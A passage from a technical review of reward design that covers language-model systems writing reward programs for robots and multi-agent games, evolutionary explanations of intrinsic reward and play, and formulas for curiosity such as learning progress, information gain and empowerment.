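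MLREF had an average success rate of 0.708 on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, compared with 0.664 for Eureka, although it was the best method on only two of the ten. Its average score on the seven tasks that Gao and colleagues also used was 3.288, compared with 2.625 for RF-Agent.

Those last averages depend heavily on one task, opening a cabinet with a robot arm. The human reward scored 0.11 there and the fitness-based one 0.04. The scale divides by the difference, 0.07, so MLREF's raw score of 0.997 becomes almost 14. Calculating from the published scores shows that this task accounts for about two-thirds of RF-Agent's lead over Eureka and nine-tenths of MLREF's lead over RF-Agent.

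### Watching the agent

Training statistics can also fail to show how an agent reached its goal. In one task used in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With the reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target instead, which a success rate counts the same as pushing it.

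Reward Design Agent therefore uses a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text. The model divides the instruction into subtasks, scores each one from 0 to 1 using videos of the trained agent, and writes an explanation for each score. The search keeps the reward whose agent has the highest average score, so the fitness function now measures how well the behavior matches the instruction.

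During one search, the humanoid learned to lean against the package. In response to the weak hand contact, the language model multiplied the reward for moving the package forward by a measure of contact that is zero unless both hands touch the package, so leaning alone earned nothing from that term. The robot had been moving the package to its target since the second round, but its alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over the search.

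Across four humanoid tasks, average alignment was 0.70, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, though the success rate was slightly lower than Eureka's. Another vision-language model produced these alignment scores, and it could miss the same problems as the one used as a judge during the search. Human judges would be a more independent check.

### Letting the language model run the search

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, object that most systems fix in advance which earlier attempts go into the language model's prompts. In their tree search on one task, 79 per cent of the 128 reward programs never appeared in a later prompt.

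In the ARBO system, the language model works as a software agent with access to a folder of files. It can open any earlier reward program, its training curves or its error messages. It keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, then chooses what to try next. A separate program, which the language model can't alter, does the training and scoring. A fixed schedule determines when the model refines the best reward and when it starts afresh, because an agent left to itself might keep refining one idea.

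On the ten two-handed tasks, ARBO reached an average success rate of 0.918 with 128 candidates per task, compared with 0.792 for Eureka, the best of the five earlier systems in the test. These are the highest scores seen during each search, with a single random seed, so selection error probably inflates them. ARBO also needed about 177,000 input tokens (pieces of text) per candidate, compared with about 3,900 for Eureka. The extra input may still be worthwhile, since training an agent with one candidate took about an hour on average. On traffic-signal tasks, where the agent gets informative feedback at every step, all the systems finished with nearly the same performance.

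The comparisons give conflicting results for the older systems. Gao and colleagues found RF-Agent clearly ahead of Eureka on two-handed tasks from this benchmark. Liu and colleagues found Eureka slightly ahead, 0.664 to 0.651, and Li and colleagues found it ahead by 0.792 to 0.707. The three groups used different language models and allowed 512, about 80 and 128 candidates, respectively. Each group's new system came first in its own test, so there is little basis yet for a general ranking.

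### The optimal reward problem with one world

Ma and colleagues took their definition of the problem from Singh and colleagues, and the later papers on these systems repeat it in similar forms. With the letters used earlier in this report, it reads:

r⋆ = arg max_{r ∈ R} F( A_M(r) )

Here A_M(r) is the policy that learning algorithm A produces in world M with reward r. The formula differs from the original in two ways.

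First, F scores a trained policy instead of the agent's whole life. Li and colleagues, for example, score the best policy that the agent reaches at any point in training. A reward can therefore score as well as one that works from the start, even if the agent fails for most of the training run and succeeds only at the end. This suits a robot that trains in simulation, where failures use only computer time, but it would not suit an animal or a robot that has to learn while it works.

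Second, researchers no longer average over a family of worlds. They usually run a new search for each task and test the winning reward on that same task, so the results show that language models can write good rewards, but not that those rewards work on other tasks.

ARBO's power-grid task has 16 "held-out" scenarios, each a four-week record of electricity demand. The agent never trains on them, but the search uses scores on them to choose the reward, so the term "held-out" can be misleading.

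### A reward program for a family of tasks

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) tests whether a reward function written by a language model transfers across a family of tasks. The language model first develops reward programs on one set of scenarios. A fixed formula selects one program, and Urgun freezes its code. New agents then train with the frozen program on scenarios that the language model could not access during the search. These agents start with random networks, so they carry over no skills from earlier training.

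Urgun ran this protocol on two families of games for teams of agents. In Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen, and the team earns 20 points for each dish it delivers. In SMAX, a team fights enemies that follow built-in rules, and it earns 1 point for winning, so its average score is its win rate.

| Family | Development scenarios | Held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked | Three kitchens | A kitchen with a counter between the cooks, and one with a counter in the middle |
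| SMAX | 8 units against 9, 5 against 6, and 5 against 5 with random unit types | 10 units against 11, and 10 against 10 with random unit types |

Each family has its own reward program. At every step, the program computes an extra reward ρᵢ for each team member i, using the states before and after the step, the team's actions, the task reward and a small memory that lasts one episode. The agent trains on

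rᵢ = r_task + λ ρᵢ

with λ fixed at 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.01 in SMAX. The program doesn't receive the name of the scenario, though it could infer it from the layout or the size of the team. The baseline is each game's default shaping, which rewards steps such as putting an ingredient in a pot or reducing an enemy's health. For every reward, the final score counts only the task reward.

The search produces six programs, two in each of three rounds. Before writing a program, the language model can read the environment's code, inspect recorded behavior, and write its own analysis tools. It can also test drafts in up to two full training runs, called probes. The model writes the two programs in a round in independent sessions, each with access to all the results from earlier rounds.

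Two cases from development show how the language model used this freedom. In one kitchen, it analysed eight recorded episodes and found that the second pot stayed empty throughout. It then wrote a reward that accounted for demand and shared some of the credit for production between the cooks. Agents trained with this reward used both pots, and their average number of deliveries rose from nine to twelve. In the battle of 5 against 6, agents trained with an early draft won only 22 of 256 fights. The language model looked at missed chances to fire, removed a penalty for each unit's own death, and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the next draft won 238. Each result comes from a single training seed, and several terms changed at once, so the results don't show which change mattered.

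### Selecting and testing the program

After the six programs have trained agents on all three development scenarios, the one with the highest value of S wins:

S(R) = (1/|D|) Σ_{m ∈ D} [ J_m(R) − J_m^nat ] / max( |J_m^nat|, 1 )

D is the set of development scenarios, J_m(R) is the average task score in scenario m with program R, and J_m^nat is the score with the default reward. A kitchen whose score rises from 100 to 150 contributes 50/100, or 0.5. Win rates never exceed 1, so their denominator is 1, and a rise from 0.2 to 0.7 also contributes 0.5.

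S is an average, and the result on the worst scenario is used separately only to break ties. The default reward is not among the candidates, so the guarantee for the optimal reward doesn't hold even on the development scenarios. Adding the default as a seventh candidate would restore the guarantee on those scenarios, apart from noise in the scores.

Urgun then trained ten agents or teams for each reward in each held-out scenario. In SMAX, he also ran two control searches with the same number of programs and probes. One gave the language model standard diagnostic reports but no access to raw records or its own analysis tools. The other imitated Eureka by refining the previous round's best program using feedback on each term.

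| Training reward | Divided kitchen | Central counter | 10 against 11 | 10 against 10 | SMAX average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 100 | 100 | 27.3% | 74.6% | 51.0% |
| Eureka-style control | not tested | not tested | 87.6% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
| Fixed diagnostics | not tested | not tested | 91.2% | 77.1% | 84.2% |
| GARDEN | 158.2 | 152.5 | 96.1% | 83.6% | 89.9% |

The kitchen scores are percentages of the default result, so the gains there were 58.2 and 52.5 per cent. The second gain is less certain, with a standard error of 15.8 points. The results are still good evidence of transfer, because the same program helped in two kitchens that were not used to select it.

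The choice of baseline may exaggerate these gains. JaxMARL, the library that supplies both games, normally reduces Overcooked's default shaping as training goes on. Urgun kept the shaping at a constant weight to match the generated reward, and didn't test the decreasing version.

In SMAX, most of the improvement came from replacing the default reward with any of the generated ones. Even the Eureka-style reward gained an average of 28.2 points over the default, compared with 38.9 for GARDEN. But the Eureka-style reward did worse than the default in the 10-against-10 battle.

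GARDEN's 5.7-point lead over fixed diagnostics is harder to interpret. Urgun ran each search only once, and the standard errors, mostly around one point, measure variation among agents trained with the same reward, not variation in reward programs between searches. A second search with either method might have changed the order. GARDEN also made 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each control, and used more than four times as much input text. Its advantage could come from better evidence, more computation, or both.

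One of the two held-out SMAX scenarios was not fully held out, because Urgun had looked at it in pilot experiments before he fixed the study's design. Two scenarios per family are also too few to estimate how often the reward would help across all possible kitchens or battles.

### Why six candidates can be enough

GARDEN's search needed little simulation. Each program had three assessments and at most two probes, and each of these took 4,997,120 steps. By this report's own arithmetic, that comes to at most

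6 × (3 + 2) × 4,997,120 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁸ steps

per family, without the baseline runs, the pilots or the final test. The estimate for the exhaustive search in the Boxes world was about 1,400 times as large, although its reward functions had only seven numbers and GARDEN's can be any program that fits the interface.

Six random programs would almost certainly have been useless. Alet and colleagues built their curiosity programs from sensible parts, and still only about 0.5 per cent of those they searched did significantly better than the rest. Six random draws from that set would include at least one of these better programs about 3 per cent of the time. GARDEN could succeed with only six programs because the language model had already learned useful things about code, games and rewards, and could examine the scenarios before proposing any.

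Other experiments support this explanation. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with the stronger GPT-4o, Eureka's average score rose from 0.63 to 2.00 with the same number of candidates. Excluding the cabinet task, it rose from about 0.83 to 1.19, nearly as much as it would have from switching to tree search. In ARBO, a language model without step-by-step reasoning produced almost no improvement on most tasks.

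A language model's prior knowledge makes it harder to say what counts as a new task. Ma and colleagues chose benchmarks released around or after GPT-4's training cutoff, so that its training data was unlikely to include much about them. Both of GARDEN's held-out kitchens are standard layouts from a benchmark published in 2019. The language model could not open their files during the search, but its training data may have included information about them. A test on newly invented kitchens would rule this out.

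The same knowledge can also steer the search away from good rewards. In Fish-or-Bait, the best reward for some lifetimes penalised the agent for eating fish, which few people would suggest after reading the task description. Language models can still produce less obvious rewards. Ma and colleagues found a few that correlated negatively with the human-written ones and worked much better.

Prior knowledge also doesn't guarantee an optimum. GARDEN's winner is the best of six programs, and the procedure could not have shown whether a seventh would have doubled the number of dishes.

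## How evolution could produce intrinsic rewards

A language model can propose useful rewards partly because it has learned from people who already find some things worth doing. Natural selection had no such source. It is easy to see how selection could make food rewarding, since animals that didn't care about food would have starved, but harder to see why an animal should enjoy undoing a latch.

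### Monkeys that worked for nothing

In 1950, the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on complicated mechanical puzzles without any food reward. The leading theory of motivation, Clark Hull's *drive theory*, had no obvious explanation for this behavior. In drive theory, a bodily need, such as a lack of water, creates a drive, and whatever reduces the drive reinforces the behavior that came before it. Hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain are primary drives, and everything else becomes rewarding only through learning.

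Opening a latch doesn't meet a bodily need, so under Hull's theory, the puzzles had to be a secondary reward, which the monkeys enjoyed because handling objects had led to food in the past.

Singh and colleagues review two kinds of evidence against this explanation. Children start exploring very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food or comfort. The chance to explore also stays rewarding without further pairing with a primary reward, whereas a secondary reward would fade. The second is stronger evidence. Newborns feed many times a day, so they might learn some associations quickly, but a learned reward that never fades would contradict drive theory's own account of learning.

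In other experiments, hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating under some conditions, and rats crossed an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. If exploring were rewarding only because it predicts food, a hungry rat should prefer the food. Drive theory had trouble explaining even eating, because animals that aren't hungry still prefer some foods to others and will eat food that meets no apparent need.

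Harlow's own answer was to add a drive for manipulating objects. This treats the reward as built in, but it drops the link between drives and bodily needs and doesn't explain why monkeys have this drive.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reward as a continuum

Singh and his co-authors argue that exploration and play became primary rewards because they raised fitness across the environments in which animals evolved. An animal can find exploration rewarding without knowing this or having gained anything from exploring before. Similarly, the search in their Boxes experiment selected a reward for opening boxes because agents with that reward later ate more.

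If this is right, we can't distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic rewards by whether they are built in, since hunger is built in too and its rewards are extrinsic. Barto and colleagues also reject defining intrinsic rewards as those that arise inside the agent, since all reward signals do. Even curiosity depends partly on what the agent's environment contains.

Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards differ only in how closely the rewarded events are tied to reproductive success, and the link is more distant for intrinsic rewards. Sex has a very direct link. Eating is less direct, because it contributes by keeping an animal alive to reproduce. Childhood play is more distant still, because its benefits come years later, through skills the child may or may not need.

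Even sex is only a predictor of reproductive success. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, cite an estimate that about 2 per cent of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth. Singh and colleagues accept that, strictly speaking, every primary reward is therefore intrinsic.

However, the scale doesn't define how to measure directness. If directness means the number of steps before fitness rises, opening a box in the Boxes world is very direct, because the agent can eat on the next step. If it means the probability that fitness rises, sex scores low. Directness also has to be judged by the link between behavior and fitness while the reward was evolving, since contraception has made sex less likely to lead to birth without making it less rewarding. The claim is therefore more useful for comparing clear cases, such as sex and play, than for ranking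 every reward.

Some researchers prefer to define intrinsic reward by its information content, so that a reward is intrinsic if it depends on how new, surprising or predictable an experience is, whatever the experience is about. The bonus for actions the agent hasn't taken recently, which helped it search three corridors for a hidden worm, is intrinsic under both this definition and the continuum. The reward for a half-open box is extrinsic under the information definition because it doesn't depend on novelty, and the thousandth box earns as much as the first. Singh and colleagues count it as intrinsic because opening a box doesn't itself raise fitness.

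This disagreement is largely about words, since one definition classifies rewards by how the agent computes them and the other by how they came to be useful. But the evolutionary account also offers a reason why so many intrinsic rewards depend on novelty or surprise. An animal carries its memory and its ability to predict into every environment, so selection can attach rewards to them even when nothing outside the animal stays the same.

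### Simulations in which rewards evolve

Unlike the exhaustive search in the Boxes experiment, some simulations let rewards evolve in a population, with less guidance from the researchers.

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether agents could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. Their agents lived in a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. The action network chose its moves, starting from inherited weights and changing as the agent learned. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a single number, E, and its inherited weights stayed fixed for life. The agent's reward was the change in that number from one step to the next:

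rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what the agent senses at step t. If the evaluation network gave a high number to nearby plants, a step towards a plant was rewarding. Agents with useful evaluations tended to live longer and leave more offspring, which inherited the same evaluations with some mutations. A preference for plants could therefore evolve without anyone programming it in.

Ackley and Littman found that learning and evolution together produced lasting populations more successfully than either did alone. They gave no statistical tests and few of the settings, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of agent. A trial ended when the whole population had died or after 2,000 steps:

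| Type of agent | Average survival of the population, in steps |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

Combining evolution and learning again did best, and its lead of about 60 steps is convincing given standard errors of 5 to 8 steps. But the agents inherited both networks, so the lead could come from better rewards, better starting behavior or both. Two thousand steps also leave little time for evolution, which on its own did worse than random movement. Replacing the neural networks with short lists of soft rules added about 200 steps, more than three times the gain from adding evolution to learning.

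In runs of millions of steps, Ackley and Littman had seen two further effects, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo describe but did not test. In the *Baldwin effect*, behavior that agents at first have to learn becomes inborn over generations. In *shielding*, good inborn behavior protects a bad evaluation network from selection. If every agent is born running away from carnivores, an agent whose evaluation network favors carnivores may do no worse than the rest. A useless or even harmful reward can therefore persist, as long as something else protects the animal from its effects.

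Uchibe and Doya evolved intrinsic rewards in real robots in *Finding intrinsic rewards by embodied evolution and constrained reinforcement learning* (2008). Three wheeled robots shared a walled area with battery packs and obstacles. They had to avoid collisions, recharge from the batteries and "mate" by exchanging their program settings over infrared. The researchers fixed the rewards for these three tasks, treated them as constraints and let the intrinsic reward evolve. Each robot tried to maximise its intrinsic reward while still doing well enough at the tasks. The robots evolved intrinsic rewards for seeing batteries and other robots, which led them to approach both.

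The constraints were essential, because a robot without them wandered around. The experiment therefore shows that evolution can add useful intermediate rewards once someone has specified the important ones, but not that it can find the important ones. In *Darwinian embodied evolution of the learning ability for survival*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya came closer to natural conditions. They evolved the reward functions of virtual agents that took turns controlling a few robots, and selection happened without any explicit communication of the agents' fitness.

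Teichmann, Alonso and Broom (2015), in *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, calculate rewards rather than letting them evolve. They assume that a predator population has already reached a stable size, so the energy its members get from prey equals the energy they spend on staying alive and hunting. From this they work out how much each prey animal must be worth. If a predator spends 100 units of energy a day and catches five prey, each must supply 20 units, or 25 if the catch falls to four. In the full model, prey must also be worth more when it is toxic or takes longer to handle. The required value falls if some of the prey only look toxic.

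If the assumptions hold, the fitness component of a predator's reward should have these values. The model can't show whether predators' brains assign such values.

None of these studies shows curiosity or play evolving. Ackley and Littman's agents evolved evaluations of their surroundings, and Uchibe and Doya's robots evolved an attraction to things they needed. The best evidence that selection can produce a reward for play comes from the purpose-built Boxes world.

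### Why it can pay to enjoy eating

Economists have reached a similar conclusion by asking why people have any desires apart from leaving descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels answer with a model of a single decision.

An agent can eat some food or leave it. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p. If it doesn't, the probability is q. Let Δ be the true difference, p − q, and δ the agent's estimate of that difference. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of eating, so it eats if

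δ + y > 0

Samuelson and Swinkels look for the y that leads to the most successes. If the true difference tends to be larger when the estimate is larger, the best y satisfies

𝔼[ Δ | δ = −y ] = 0

The agent is undecided when its estimate is −y. The equation requires that eating makes no difference on average in those cases. If the agent's estimates are already right when it thinks the options are equal, y is zero and eating needs no reward of its own.

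In one of their examples, the agent knows p exactly, and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's information about it is worthless, so its estimate is a random number between 0 and 1. The best y is then 1/3. The resulting success rates, which follow from the model by direct calculation, are:

| Agent | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Values only success | 50.0% |
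| Also enjoys eating (y = 1/3) | 52.5% |
| Knows that q is 1/3 | 55.6% |

A liking for food recovers four-ninths of what the agent loses through ignorance. This is the same argument as the one about bounded agents, except that here the agent makes a single decision instead of learning over a lifetime.

Selection could in principle have improved the agent's beliefs instead, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this is much harder. Mutations can easily make an animal like carrots slightly more, and the animals that like them the right amount will do best, however complicated the reason. Building knowledge of vitamin A into a brain would take far more changes. An animal also can't learn for itself which foods lead to healthy births, because it has too few offspring. Samuelson and Swinkels credit Robson (2001) with the related point that an agent rewarded only for descendants would have too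 small a sample to learn from.

Their model also implies that a reward should make up for what the agent fails to understand about an act, not match the act's full value. Courtship, for example, needs no reward of its own if the agent enjoys sex and knows that courtship leads to it. This suggests that young animals should find play rewarding because they can't tell what it will be good for.

An agent with worse information may need a stronger reward. Suppose the true difference averages a + bδ when the estimate is δ. The best y is then a/b. If a is 0.1, the best y is 0.2 when b is 0.5, and 2 when b is 0.05. Since estimates can't go below −1, a y of 2 means that the agent always eats. Samuelson and Swinkels compare this to blinking, which people can put off for a few seconds but not for long, whatever they think about it.

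### Rewards that depend on expectations

Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, treat happiness as a reward signal with a lowest and a highest level, and assume that people can't notice very small differences in it.

Suppose happiness runs from 0 to 1, the smallest noticeable difference is 0.01, and a forager can bring home up to 1,000 berries. If happiness rises evenly with the harvest, each berry adds 0.001, and the forager can't tell a patch with 500 berries from one with 505. If the whole scale covers only harvests from 450 to 550, the same two patches differ by 0.05, which the forager can notice. But in a good season, with harvests from 800 to 900, every patch would give the maximum, and the forager would have no reason to prefer one over another.

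The scale therefore has to move with what the forager can reasonably expect, judging by past harvests and the neighbors' harvests. On this account, people get used to good fortune and compare themselves with others because a signal with a limited range works best that way. The drawback is that the happiness from a permanent improvement doesn't last.

If the reward scale shifts as an agent succeeds, an agent that foresees getting used to success has less reason to work for it. In *The evolution of decision and experienced utility* (2011), Robson and Samuelson argue that evolution may have reduced this problem by separating decision utility, which guides people's choices, from experienced utility, which is what they feel afterward. Decision utility routinely overestimates how strongly they will feel.

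Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, tested habituation and comparison on reinforcement-learning agents, using the idea of an optimal reward. They gave their agents a reward with three terms:

r = w₁ r_task + w₂ (r_task − expected) + w₃ (r_task − aspiration)

The first term is the reward from the task. The second is how far that reward exceeds what the agent expected, so it fades as the agent gets used to an outcome. The third compares the reward with a level the agent aspires to. In a wide range of simulated worlds, agents whose reward included such comparisons learned faster and collected more task reward than agents that received the task reward alone. They were also less "happy", meaning they received less of their own reward. When aspirations were too high, or many options were similar, the comparisons made the agents perform worse.

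Part of this advantage arises because the third term, when the aspiration level is fixed, subtracts a constant from every reward, which has the same effect on a Q-learner as optimistic starting values. Dubey and her co-authors also chose the three terms themselves. Their results show that habituation and comparison can help a learner, but not that evolution would find them among other possible rewards.

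### Reward as the reduction of a need

Drive theory has a modern successor, which keeps Hull's central idea and adds mathematics. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin describe the body by several quantities hᵢ, such as its stores of water and energy, each with an ideal level hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the body is from this ideal, and reward is the reduction in drive:

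D = ( Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ )^(1/m)

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

If n is 4 and m is 2, an animal that is four units short of food gets a reward of 16 − 9 = 7 for eating one unit. An animal only one unit short gets 1, and one that needs nothing gets −1. Thirst also makes food less rewarding. If an animal is one unit short of food and two units short of water, eating one unit reduces the drive from about 4.12 to 4, so the reward is only about 0.12.

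This reward is almost a shaping reward. With the animal's discount factor γ, it can be written as

Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁ = ( Dₜ − γDₜ₊₁ ) − (1 − γ) Dₜ₊₁

The first bracket is potential-based shaping with −D as the potential, so it doesn't affect which policies are best. The last term is a small penalty for every step on which the body is away from its ideal. Maximising this reward is therefore the same as minimising discounted deviations, as Keramati and Gutkin prove. With no discounting, the penalty would be zero, and an animal would gain nothing by relieving its hunger sooner if it ended up in the same condition.

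The formula explains why the value of food depends on the state of the body, which a fixed reward per meal does not. It doesn't explain why Harlow's monkeys solved puzzles, which brought them neither water nor energy. A theorist could add a need for stimulation with its own ideal level, but would have to measure that level independently. Otherwise, the theory could fit any amount of curiosity.

The homeostatic and evolutionary accounts are compatible. Keramati and Gutkin describe the form some rewards take, and Singh and colleagues suggest why rewards take the form they do. The thirst penalty in the Hungry-Thirsty experiment fits both accounts, since a search for higher fitness selected a reward based on a bodily need.

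### Goals that people set themselves

People also pursue goals that evolution could not have specifically selected for, such as running a marathon in under four hours. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, extend the homeostatic idea to these goals. They propose that people keep track of where they are and where they want to be on several dimensions at once, and that getting closer is rewarding. The runner chooses the target time, but it works like the body's ideal water level.

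Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, study how people invent such goals. They asked people to make up games in a simulated room with toys and furniture, and translated each game into a short program that gives points for what a player does. A game of throwing balls into a bin, for example, becomes a rule that counts the throws that land in it. The researchers then built a model that writes new games. When the model's games were similar in kind to the human games, human judges could not tell them apart.

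A self-set goal doesn't fit neatly into the division between primary and secondary reward. It isn't built in, because a person can invent it on the spot, and it doesn't need to have been paired with food. The evolutionary account can still cover such goals if selection produced a general ability to set goals and made progress towards them rewarding. That would explain why people enjoy reaching targets, but not why one person chooses marathons and another chess, so much of the explanation would have to come from the individual rather than from evolution.

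### Can the evolutionary account be wrong?

An obvious objection is that people can invent an evolutionary story for any reward. They could explain why monkeys like puzzles by saying that puzzles taught the monkeys' ancestors something useful, but if monkeys ignored puzzles, they could say that ignoring them saved energy.

The optimal reward framework doesn't remove this problem by itself. It gives a definite answer once the agent, its lifetime, the environments and the possible rewards are fixed, but for real animals all of these are uncertain. In Sorg's Fish-or-Bait world, the best reward reversed when the lifetime changed, so someone free to choose the lifetime afterwards could have explained either reward. Shielding also shows that not every evolved reward is useful.

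The objection has less force against the claim that exploration is a primary reward. That claim rests on experiments with living animals and children, and would hold even if the evolutionary explanation were wrong. The evolutionary explanation, that exploration and play became rewarding because they raised fitness, is the part that needs testing.

One could test this account by predicting differences between species before measuring them. In the Boxes world, rewarding play helped most when agents had a long time to learn a skill before any food appeared. A young animal whose parents feed it is in a similar position. Play should be more rewarding in species whose young depend on their parents for a long time and need difficult skills as adults. If species with short, independent childhoods played just as eagerly, the account would lose support.

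A more direct test would use animals with short generations. Researchers could keep some populations where exploring leads to food and others where it only uses energy, then raise the descendants of both under identical conditions. The account predicts that descendants of the first group will work harder for a chance to explore, even if exploring has never brought them food. They should also keep working harder as exploring continues to bring no food. If they stopped, the groups might differ in how quickly they learn rather than in what they find rewarding.

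Simulations could help if researchers generated the worlds at random or based them on field data, instead of building worlds that favor play. Candidate rewards could include ones for reducing needs, for novelty and for handling objects. The researchers would then not have arranged in advance the share of worlds in which each kind of reward does best, and for play that share could be close to zero.

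## Formulas for curiosity and other intrinsic rewards

Many researchers derive a reward for curiosity from a general principle instead of evolving it or searching for it. The agent usually receives the sum

r = r_task + β r_int

where r_int is the intrinsic reward and β its weight. The formulas for r_int depend only on things every agent has, such as a record of past visits or a model that makes predictions. A designer can therefore use the same formula in a maze, a video game or a robot. If one formula worked well everywhere, nobody would need a separate search for each task family.

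### A room with a television and a box

An imaginary room with a blank wall, a television and a box shows how the main formulas differ. On each step the agent chooses one of these places and presses one of four buttons there. The wall's buttons do nothing. Every button on the television brings up a new picture of 20 pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and the agent already knows these probabilities. One of the box's buttons always opens the lid, which closes again before the next step, but the agent has to find out which button it is. There is no task reward.

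The simplest formula is the *visit-count bonus*, for example

r = 1 / √n(s, a)

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s. In the room, the bonus shrinks at the same rate for all 12 buttons, so the agent presses them equally often. It learns to open the box, but spends two-thirds of its time on the wall and the television. Other versions count observations instead of actions. The television can show 2²⁰ pictures, about a million, so even a thousand presses would probably bring up no repeats, and this agent would keep watching.

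A *prediction-error* reward is higher the less the agent expected its observation o. One version, surprisal, is

r = −log₂ p(o | h)

where p(o | h) is the probability that the agent's model gave to o after history h. Each television picture is worth 20 bits, however many the agent has seen. The box is worth 2 bits in total. If the first button works, the agent gets all 2 bits at once, because it gave this a probability of 1/4. If the second works, it gets 0.415 bits for the failure and 1.585 for the success. The agent therefore watches television for the rest of its life, which researchers call the *noisy-TV problem*.

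Some methods measure prediction error only on features of the observation that the agent can predict or affect. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* that these methods are still sensitive to noise that the agent's own actions produce, as when it holds the remote control to a noisy TV.

Schmidhuber proposed a different remedy in 1991, which was to reward *learning progress*:

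r = log₂ p_new(o) − log₂ p_old(o)

Here p_old is the model's prediction before it learns from o, and p_new is its prediction for the same event afterwards. The agent learns nothing from a television picture, so p_old and p_new are equal and the reward is zero. If the first button on the box fails, the probability of that failure rises from 3/4 to 1, which gives a reward of 0.415 bits. The box again gives a total reward of 2 bits and then nothing.

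*Information gain* measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about θ, the unknown facts about its world:

r = Σ_θ p(θ | h, o) log₂ [ p(θ | h, o) / p(θ | h) ]

Elmoznino and colleagues treat this as the ideal reward for an agent whose only goal is to learn how its environment works. In the room, θ is the identity of the right button, and information gain gives exactly the same reward as learning progress.

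*Empowerment* rewards control over the environment instead of knowledge of it. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action A can carry about its next observation O′:

r(s) = max_{p(a)} I(A; O′ | s)

Empowerment is zero at the television because every button leads to the same distribution of pictures. It is 1 bit at the box once the agent knows the right button, since the agent can then choose whether the lid opens. But if the agent calculates empowerment from its own model, the value at the box is zero at first, because all four buttons look alike.

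| Intrinsic reward | Television | Box while learning | Box afterwards | Long-run behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count of actions | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks | Presses all buttons equally |
| Count of observations | Stays high | Shrinks | Shrinks | Watches television |
| Prediction error | 20 bits per step | 2 bits in total | 0 | Watches television |
| Learning progress | 0 | 2 bits in total | 0 | Loses interest in everything |
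| Information gain | 0 | 2 bits in total | 0 | Loses interest in everything |
| Empowerment | 0 | Rises from 0 to 1 bit | 1 bit per step | Stays at the box |

Learning progress and information gain look best here, but that result depends on the agent knowing that the pixels are random. If it starts out thinking that each pixel's probability of being black could be anything from 0 to 1, the first picture has an expected information gain of 5.6 bits, compared with 0.8 for the first press at the box. An agent that always chose the larger gain would watch about 16 pictures before trying the box. It wouldn't get stuck, since the expected gain falls to 0.14 bits by the hundredth picture, but it would first spend time learning the pixels' probabilities, which are useless to it.

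Losing interest can also be a drawback. In the Boxes world where food appeared only halfway through life, an agent rewarded for information gain would have stopped opening boxes long before then.

Measuring learning progress is harder with neural networks, because errors on noisy observations fluctuate from one step to the next. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) therefore train a second network to predict how large the first network's error was before its latest update. The reward is this expected old error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. Assuming Gaussian noise and some further conditions, they prove that the reward is at least a constant times the information gain, and zero exactly when the gain is zero. They call it a monotone indicator of information gain, but this lower bound doesn't guarantee that a higher reward means more information. They report that,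 in tests with added noise, their agents explored more of a 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games than agents with earlier formulas.

### A bonus that makes up for cheap planning

These formulas reward learning or control for its own sake. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, instead start with an agent whose goal is task reward and ask how much exploration would help it get more.

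Suppose an open lid now gives a reward of 1 and the wall gives 0.3. An ideal Bayesian learner plans with its beliefs as part of the state, so it takes into account what it would know after each press. It can calculate that at most three failures would reveal the right button, and that it could then collect 1 on every step. But the number of possible beliefs is usually enormous or infinite, so planning this way is rarely feasible.

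A planner that needs less computation averages over all the worlds it considers possible and plans as if its beliefs will never change. In this average world, an untried button opens the lid a quarter of the time, no matter how often the agent presses it. Pressing it is worth 0.25 per step, so the agent stays at the wall, which gives 0.3 per step. The agent would update its beliefs after pressing a button, but it never presses one because the planner ignores the value of what it would learn.

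The *variance-based bonus* pays the agent to make up for this loss:

r_int(s, a) = β_R σ_R(s, a) + β_P √( Σ_s′ σ²_P(s′ | s, a) )

Here σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the expected reward and of each transition probability across the worlds the agent considers possible. An untried button has a 1/4 chance of always opening the lid and a 3/4 chance of never opening it. The probabilities of "open" and "closed" each have variance 3/16, which gives a bonus of 0.61β_P. The agent will try a button if 0.25 + 0.61β_P is greater than 0.3, which requires β_P above about 0.08. After one press, the bonus for that button disappears.

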